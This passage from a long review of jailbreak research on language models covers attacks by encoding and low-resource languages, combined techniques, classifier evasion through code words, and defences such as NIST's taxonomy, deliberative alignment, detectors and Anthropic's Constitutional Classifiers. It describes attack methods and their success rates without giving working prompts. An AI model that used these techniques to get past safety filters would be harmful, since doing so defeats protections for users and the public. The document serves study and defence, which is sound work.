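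Zhang and colleagues credit *Jailbroken* with the idea of using harmless prompts as a control. Wei and colleagues had sent one harmless prompt with every attack to check whether the model could understand the format. Zhang and colleagues expanded this check into a set of 100 harmless requests, which they scored for refusal. None of the 11 papers on disguised inputs that they reviewed had measured refusals of harmless requests in this way.

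A second encoding, which uses the bold letters of mathematical notation, produced a clearer case of mismatched generalization. Tülu-3-8B could read it easily but refused only 44% of harmful requests written in it, compared with 93% in lookalike letters and 95% in plain text. Mismatched generalization thus depends on the model and the encoding, and an unfamiliar format can also make a model refuse too much.

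The prompts also included a template telling the model that the text was encoded. On two of the four models, this template caused the loss of discrimination in the lookalike test even when the letters were normal. Earlier studies that compared only plain requests with encoded ones may therefore have attributed an effect of the surrounding instructions to the encoding.

Zhang and colleagues followed one small model through a published three-stage training recipe and measured how much more often it refused harmful requests than harmless ones. The difference grew from 55 to 80 percentage points in plain text and from 20 to 46 in encoded text, so encoded text was about 35 points behind both before and after training. For this model, at least, the result agrees with the argument in "Jailbroken" that more of the same training will not make safety generalize as widely as ability.

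### Newer models in other languages

Translation alone is now much less effective at jailbreaking commercial models. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested seven of them, all released in 2024 or early 2025, with 47 requests in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu (Zulu). Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, with rates of 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. An earlier test of GPT-3.5 on the full set of requests had found a rate of 83% in Kiswahili. English still had the lowest rate on every model, but the differences between languages were small enough to be due to chance.

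In multi-turn conversations, using isiZulu instead of English no longer gave attackers an advantage. Marx and Dunaiski's attacks had an average success rate of 73% in English and 49% in machine-translated isiZulu. Native speakers who corrected the prompts and adapted to the replies raised the isiZulu rate to 62%. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor. However, human attackers also raised the English rate to 88% without any translation, so much of the gain may have come from adapting to the model's replies.

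Results for open models are less reassuring and vary by language. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), government AI institutes from several countries tested two such models in ten languages. Safeguards outside English were usually slightly weaker, within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest of the five areas tested. In some languages, including Malay and Telugu, a model would begin with a warning and then give partial harmful instructions.

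Much larger gaps appear in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026). Qwen2.5-14B complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba and 92.0% in Tajik. The institutes' ten languages did not include Belarusian, Yoruba or Tajik, so their modest average is weak evidence about compliance in those three.

Research on models' internal workings has begun to address the question that Yong and colleagues left open. A model's refusals seem to depend partly on a particular direction in its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. According to the literature review in *Minionese* (2026), work on 14 languages found that this direction carries over from one language to another, but that harmful and harmless requests are less clearly separated inside the model when they are not in English. If that is right, the model still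 has the means to refuse in other languages but is worse at detecting when it should.

### Whether the answers are any use

A model that does not refuse may still give a useless answer. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) raised this objection to jailbreak research in general, and to Yong and colleagues in particular, in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They re-ran a Scots Gaelic request for which Yong and colleagues had printed a shortened answer. The same version of GPT-4 gave three new answers that started much like the printed one, but none contained useful information. This test of one request casts doubt on the practical value of the 43% figure for Scots Gaelic but does not provide a corrected figure.

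To measure usefulness, Souly and colleagues built a benchmark of 313 harmful requests and an automatic grader:

$$
\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}
$$

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal and a vague, unconvincing answer both score zero. On 1,361 answers that people had also rated, the grader overestimated harmfulness by an average of 0.012, compared with 0.484 for the common shortcut of searching for refusal phrases.

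Souly and colleagues then tested whether jailbreaks make models less able. They first applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, an open model trained not to refuse. Since Dolphin already answered without a jailbreak, any fall in score had to come from reduced ability. They also applied the jailbreaks to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals elsewhere tended to produce worse answers. They noticed this effect especially with unusual encodings.

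The objection is weaker when an attacker can switch methods, and so does not have to accept the poor answers that a cipher produces. When Souly and colleagues took the best of all their jailbreaks for each request, the average score was at least 0.95 on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1 70B.

The measured success rate of translation alone can depend on how success is judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested the four low-resource languages from Yong and colleagues' study on three small open models. Translation had the highest success rate of eight attacks, 96.0%, when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success. It had the lowest, 2.7%, when a grader followed the StrongREJECT instructions. In a check of 50 answers from one model, 31 just translated the request back into English.

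Those numbers do not show that the 79% Yong and colleagues reported was equally inflated. GPT-4 was a far more capable model, and they labelled its answers by hand using the categories from *Jailbroken*, marking an answer "unclear" if it only translated the request. But these categories did not distinguish a detailed answer from a vague one on the same topic.

Murphy and colleagues found the same gap between willingness and quality in models they fine-tuned to comply. They sorted some of their attacks by the two failure modes described in *Jailbroken*. Attacks based on competing objectives reached near-maximum StrongREJECT scores, while many of those using ciphers or low-resource languages scored much lower than their refusal rates would suggest. Murphy and colleagues think these formats probably make the answers worse, and warn that the attacks may become more dangerous as models get better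 at these encodings and languages.

This reply extends the 2023 argument about scale to cover how well a model answers, as well as whether the model understands the request. The point would matter most for a model whose answers improved but whose refusals did not. Marx and Dunaiski's results suggest that commercial developers have so far improved refusals in several low-resource languages, so greater fluency need not mean greater risk in those languages.

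### Combining attacks that fail alone

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* claims to test mismatched generalization more directly, by combining techniques that a model can resist separately. The attack on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, used a format contrasting good and bad answers, an expert role, and a demand that the model assess its own answer. The reported success rate rose from 14.3% with a single technique to 71.4% with all three.

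These percentages are weaker evidence than they appear, because they count successful categories rather than successful prompts. The study used 70 prompts in seven categories of harm, so 14.3% is one category and 71.4% is five. The breakdown reports only the contrasting format by itself. The other two ingredients appear only in combinations, so the claim that each one fails by itself is largely unsupported. Adding the expert role to the other two did not increase the number of successful categories.

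The design also does not isolate mismatched generalization. The contrasting format relies on educational framing, which the paper classifies under competing objectives. The paper also suggests that the combined tasks overload the model's reasoning about safety, which would be another cause. A better test would compare familiar and unfamiliar combinations with the same persuasive content, and use harmless requests to check that the model could handle both. The result does support the simpler point, already visible in the 2023 experiment, that resistance to one technique does not guarantee resistance to a combination.

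### Whether models learned the wrong rule

The forum essay *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* describes jailbreaks as goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in new situations.

The essay considers only requests that are plainly harmful. A model trained on much of the internet should have learned that people disapprove of answering them, and raters would not have rewarded such answers, so the training signal was correct. Companies also have strong reasons to fix the problem. Yet changing a request's language, tense or encoding can still get an answer. The essay concludes that the model learned narrow cues for refusal instead of a rule against helping people do serious harm. Llama's refusal of nearly everything written in lookalike letters fits this account,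 since those refusals depended on the text's appearance rather than its content.

Commenters on the essay object that a model can be deceived without having bad goals. Many jailbreaks use a false story in which answering would be right, and a gullible model that believes the story might be acting on good values. This objection applies to some role-play scripts, but a request in Zulu or Base64 need not contain a false story.

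Another objection is that a language model can simulate many characters, so it makes little sense to ask whether the model as a whole has the right goal. On this view, some jailbreaks replace the well-behaved assistant with another character and leave the assistant's values intact. The essay's author replies that the safety of the whole system is what matters, and that training has failed to keep the model in the assistant character. The objection is also weaker for encoding attacks, which do not ask the model to play a new character.

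The essay also argues that jailbreaks are not merely failures of robustness, because the model knows the rule and breaks it anyway. In attacks by language and encoding, however, it is unclear whether the model knows it is breaking the rule. If a model separates harmful from harmless requests less clearly in Tajik than in English, it may comply because it has not recognized the harm. When GPT-4 decoded a Base64 request and then refused it, it seems to have applied the right rule too late.

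## Use in defences, red-teaming and official documents

### The NIST taxonomy

In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included the two failure modes in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its authors, from NIST, the US and UK government AI institutes, Cisco and Northeastern University, wanted to give later standards and practice guides a common vocabulary. The guidance is voluntary.

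They sort jailbreaks under three headings and cite "Jailbroken" for the manual ones.

| Heading | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Optimization-based attacks | Automated searches for an input that produces an agreeable opening or another measurable sign of success |
| Manual methods: competing objectives | Prefix injection, refusal suppression, style restrictions, role play |
| Manual methods: mismatched generalization | Encodings such as Base64, and changes to characters, words or the whole prompt |
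| Automated model-based red teaming | One model writes attacks on a second, and a third judges the results |

*How NIST arranges jailbreak techniques.*

Much of the manual part repeats the 2023 paper's own examples, including ROT13, Morse code, Pig Latin and the swap of "pilfer" for "steal".

The two failure modes explain why a jailbreak works, but the three headings group jailbreaks by how an attacker produces them, so attacks that work for the same reason can fall under different headings. For example, an automated search for a prompt that makes the model begin its answer agreeably comes under optimization, while a written request for the same opening comes under competing objectives. Crescendo, an attack that leads a model towards a harmful answer over several turns, began as a manual method but appears under automated red teaming. A reader could wrongly conclude that competing objectives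 matter only for handwritten prompts.

Vassilev and colleagues organize NIST's advice on defence by stage (training, evaluation and deployment), and again do not use the failure modes. They also advise developers to assume, when designing systems, that an attacker will sometimes get harmful output from the model.

### Company research

Papers by company researchers mostly draw less on "Jailbroken". Anthropic's many-shot paper uses the term "competing objectives" for another attack that it combines with many-shot jailbreaking. *Mission Impossible*, by Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), all affiliated with Meta, mentions "Jailbroken" only in its literature review. Anthropic's two papers on Constitutional Classifiers, its filters against jailbreaks, do not cite "Jailbroken", although the first was part of the company's work under its Responsible Scaling Policy. A citation in a research paper like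 these is not evidence that a company's safety policy relies on the cited idea.

### Changing the training objective

Su and colleagues proposed a change to RLHF that bears directly on competing objectives. Like Wei and colleagues, they blame the KL penalty. If the earlier version of a model could give a harmful answer, the penalty works against removing that answer completely. Their altered objective, in the notation used above for RLHF, is:

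$$
J = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid x_s)\big)
$$

For a harmful request *x*, the safer version *x*<sub>s</sub> puts an instruction to follow ethical standards before the request. For a harmless request, *x*<sub>s</sub> is just *x*. The new model still receives the original request, but the penalty compares its answers with those the old model would give to the safer version. If the added instruction raised the old model's refusal rate for a request from 0.1% to 50%, the minimum penalty for always refusing would fall from about 6.9β to about 0.7β.

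The researchers tested the idea with direct preference optimization, a form of RLHF that learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. With the change, the average attack success rate across ten attacks and the unmodified request fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on HarmBench and from 28.4% to 20.9% on 100 AdvBench requests. The model scored 6.6 on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, compared with 6.8 after ordinary training.

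The instruction has to be added only to harmful requests. When Su and colleagues also added it to harmless ones, the average attack success rate was higher than after ordinary training in seven of eight comparisons.

These results support the view that the KL penalty contributes to jailbreaks, but suggest it is a fairly small part of the problem, since attacks on HarmBench still succeeded almost nine-tenths as often. The paper's own theory predicts that some weakness will persist. It proves that an attacker will probably find a jailbreak if alignment leaves harmful answers possible and the attacker can shift the model's output far enough towards them.

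### Reasoning about written rules

Deliberative alignment might help with mismatched generalization, because a rule stated in words is not tied to the language or format of particular examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the method as teaching models the text of safety rules and training them to reason about those rules before they answer. Usually, a reasoning model receives a request with the relevant rules and writes out its reasoning and an answer. A reward model filters these outputs. The developer then removes the rules from the prompts and trains on the remaining examples, so that the model has to recall the rules itself. Reinforcement learning often follows.

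OpenAI used the method on its o-series models. According to the abstract of *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), the method made the models more robust to jailbreaks, reduced refusals of harmless requests and improved generalization beyond the training distribution. Fixing mismatched generalization would require the last result to hold widely. Two studies from 2026 raise doubts about how much of the benefit comes from the reasoning.

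In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on reasoning from seven teacher models. The students learned to reason about safety but still gave some harmful answers. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each request, many requests that had initially produced a harmful answer produced safe answers more than half the time.

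Harmful answers also produced activations closer to those of the model before this training. Pathmanathan and Huang used this to choose whichever of the eight answers had the least similar activations, which reduced attack success rates by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks. Choosing at random made almost no difference. But their selection method also lowered test scores by about 8% in mathematics and 11% in general knowledge.

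This fits the looser version of the 2023 paper's argument, that safety training only partly changes an existing model. But it does not show that the harmful answers come from pretraining, because the starting models had already been instruction-tuned.

The second study, *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026), examined when refusal is determined in four open reasoning models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's activations, on the first token of the reasoning. From that token alone, the probe predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%.

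Once the researchers had fixed the first fifth of a reasoning trace, different continuations nearly always led to the same decision. Turning reasoning on left the majority decision unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts. No model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three models complied more often with both kinds of request, and gpt-oss-20b refused more often.

Ri and colleagues acknowledge that an early decision is not necessarily bad, since many requests are easy to judge. Training on written rules could also improve that first judgment, even if the visible reasoning adds little afterwards. Neither study tested the o-series, so OpenAI's reported gains may be real. However, the two studies weaken the explanation that models are safer because they reason about the request before deciding.

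### Detectors sorted by failure mode

Some researchers try to detect jailbreaks as they arrive instead of changing the model. They use the two failure modes to check that a detector works on more than one kind of attack.

Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, sorted 28 handwritten attacks into the two categories and reported results for each. Their detector measures how confident a model is about the first token of its answer, which tends to be lower for jailbreaks. To widen this gap, they add a short instruction before the prompt and rescale the probabilities. They score detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random jailbreak as more suspicious than a random harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

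On handwritten attacks based on competing objectives, the detector scored between 0.80 and 0.97 across six open models. When results on an optimized attack were included, it beat the alternatives in 11 of 12 comparisons. Another detector used perplexity, a measure of how unusual a text is to a language model, and its results show why it is useful to separate the categories. On Llama-2-7B, it scored 0.82 against the optimized attack but only 0.007 against one based on mismatched generalization, because it ranked almost every jailbreak in that attack as less suspicious than the harmless prompts.

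In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the categories to compare 19 earlier defences. They judged that 18 handle competing objectives but only 10 handle mismatched generalization. These yes-or-no judgments don't measure success rates, but they suggest that builders of detectors have paid more attention to competing objectives.

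Covering both categories is still a weak standard for a defence. The detector HiddenDetect caught almost none of the jailbreaks when Hangtao Zhang and colleagues optimized an attack against it. Their own detector, which tracks how a prompt's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer, caught 85% of the attacks designed to evade it on Vicuna-7B. In these tests, the attacker had full access to the model and detector, which few real attackers would have.

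A more detailed list of techniques can also help a detector directly. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), GPT-5 recognized 65.9% of 91 jailbreak attempts without such a list and 78.0% with one. All 91 were attacks, so the comparison does not show whether the list caused more false alarms.

### Testing safety-capability parity

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a good test of the proposal that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because several of the classifiers are smaller than the model they guard.

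In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers as the model writes them. They started from written rules about what the model may and may not discuss, and had a language model generate examples of both. They then translated and paraphrased the examples and applied known jailbreaks to them. This directly addresses gaps in coverage, although the researchers do not describe it in the terms used in "Jailbroken".

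In the first version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded itself, so the guard had parity with the model it protected. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the system and estimates that 183 actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a dangerous field. None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the system also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

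For the second version, Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to protect an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet from questions about chemical weapons. On a set of jailbreaks that included methods absent from the training data, the guarded model blocked 95% of attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. They also did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet when Anthropic only prompted it to act as a filter.

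*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes further attacks that exposed a weakness. Attackers scattered a request through a long prompt, or had the model answer in riddles and code words. The answer classifier did not see the prompt, so it could not interpret a code word if the key was there. In such cases the guarded model could interpret something that its filter could not, as the parity argument predicts. But the filter lacked context as much as ability, and Anthropic fixed the problem by having one classifier read the prompt and answer together.

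To reduce compute use, the company next put a lightweight classifier in front of a better one, and later replaced the lightweight classifier with a linear probe on the guarded model's activations.

| System | Model guarded | Serious flaws found | Attack queries | Relative cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
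| One classifier reading both | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and Haiku 4.5 together | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

*Anthropic's successive systems. A serious flaw is an attack that answered more than five of eight questions at least half as fully as an unguarded model.*

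The last system had the lowest rate of flaws per query, but attackers found too few flaws to rank it reliably above the two before it. At the third system's rate, they would have found about 1.7 flaws in the 198,000 queries made against the last system, and they found one.

Under the strict version of parity, a filter must match the model in general ability. Haiku counts against this version because it worked as a filter despite being less capable than the models it guarded. Specialized training made up for much of the difference. A filter also has an easier task than the model. For example, Anthropic trained its prompt classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication, and a filter can sometimes recognize such an attempt without decoding the message.

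The results better support a narrower version of the claim, in which the filter must be able to understand whatever the model can be made to read or write. Claude 3.5 Haiku could answer simple questions even in ROT13, so it is hardly the kind of weak filter that Wei and colleagues had in mind. In Anthropic's tests, larger classifiers were also consistently more robust. All these systems block requests about a few dangerous subjects, so they provide little evidence about filters for every kind of harmful request.

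Probes unexpectedly satisfy the narrower version. A probe is far simpler than the model, but it reads activations that the model has already computed, so it can use the information they contain. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 did almost as well as a classifier trained from Haiku 4.5. The probe also adds negligible computation. They estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter model.

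A probe that relies on the model's understanding could also share its blind spots. If a model does not represent a request in Tajik as clearly harmful, the probe may miss it too. NIST similarly warns that filters may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor. In Anthropic's tests, the probe and the separate classifier tended to make different mistakes, and the two together did better than either alone. This is a reason to combine different kinds of safeguards, which the principle that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model does not cover.

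### Robustness and scale

Leading models have become much harder to jailbreak on the subjects these systems cover. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found no way to make the model answer all eight questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. They found one serious flaw, which took 30 hours to find. However, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage system guarding Claude Opus 4, using automated tools and considerable effort.

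Little of this improvement came from scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was far more capable than the models of early 2023, yet without classifiers it blocked only 14% of the attacks in Anthropic's test. Adding classifiers raised this to 95%. The 14% figure overstates the model's weakness in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only attacks that could get harmful answers from a model without safety training.

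More reasoning did not substitute for them in the open models that Ri and colleagues studied. Forcing those models to reason for longer did not change the pattern. Pathmanathan and Huang likewise found that larger teacher models did not reliably produce safer student models.

Successive chatbots differ in training as well as scale, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of scale. Anthropic's experiment with classifiers comes closer to doing so, because it used the same amount of training data for models of five sizes. The larger classifiers were more robust, and the larger prompt classifiers also lost less accuracy on unfamiliar attacks. With many-shot jailbreaking, by contrast, larger chatbots were easier to break.

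The difference may come from the models' training. The classifiers were trained on translations, disguises and known jailbreaks, and had only one task, whereas a chatbot must also follow instructions and continue text plausibly. Size may therefore improve safety when the safety training is broad and no other objective competes with it. Wei and colleagues claimed that scale alone would not be enough, and these results are consistent with that.
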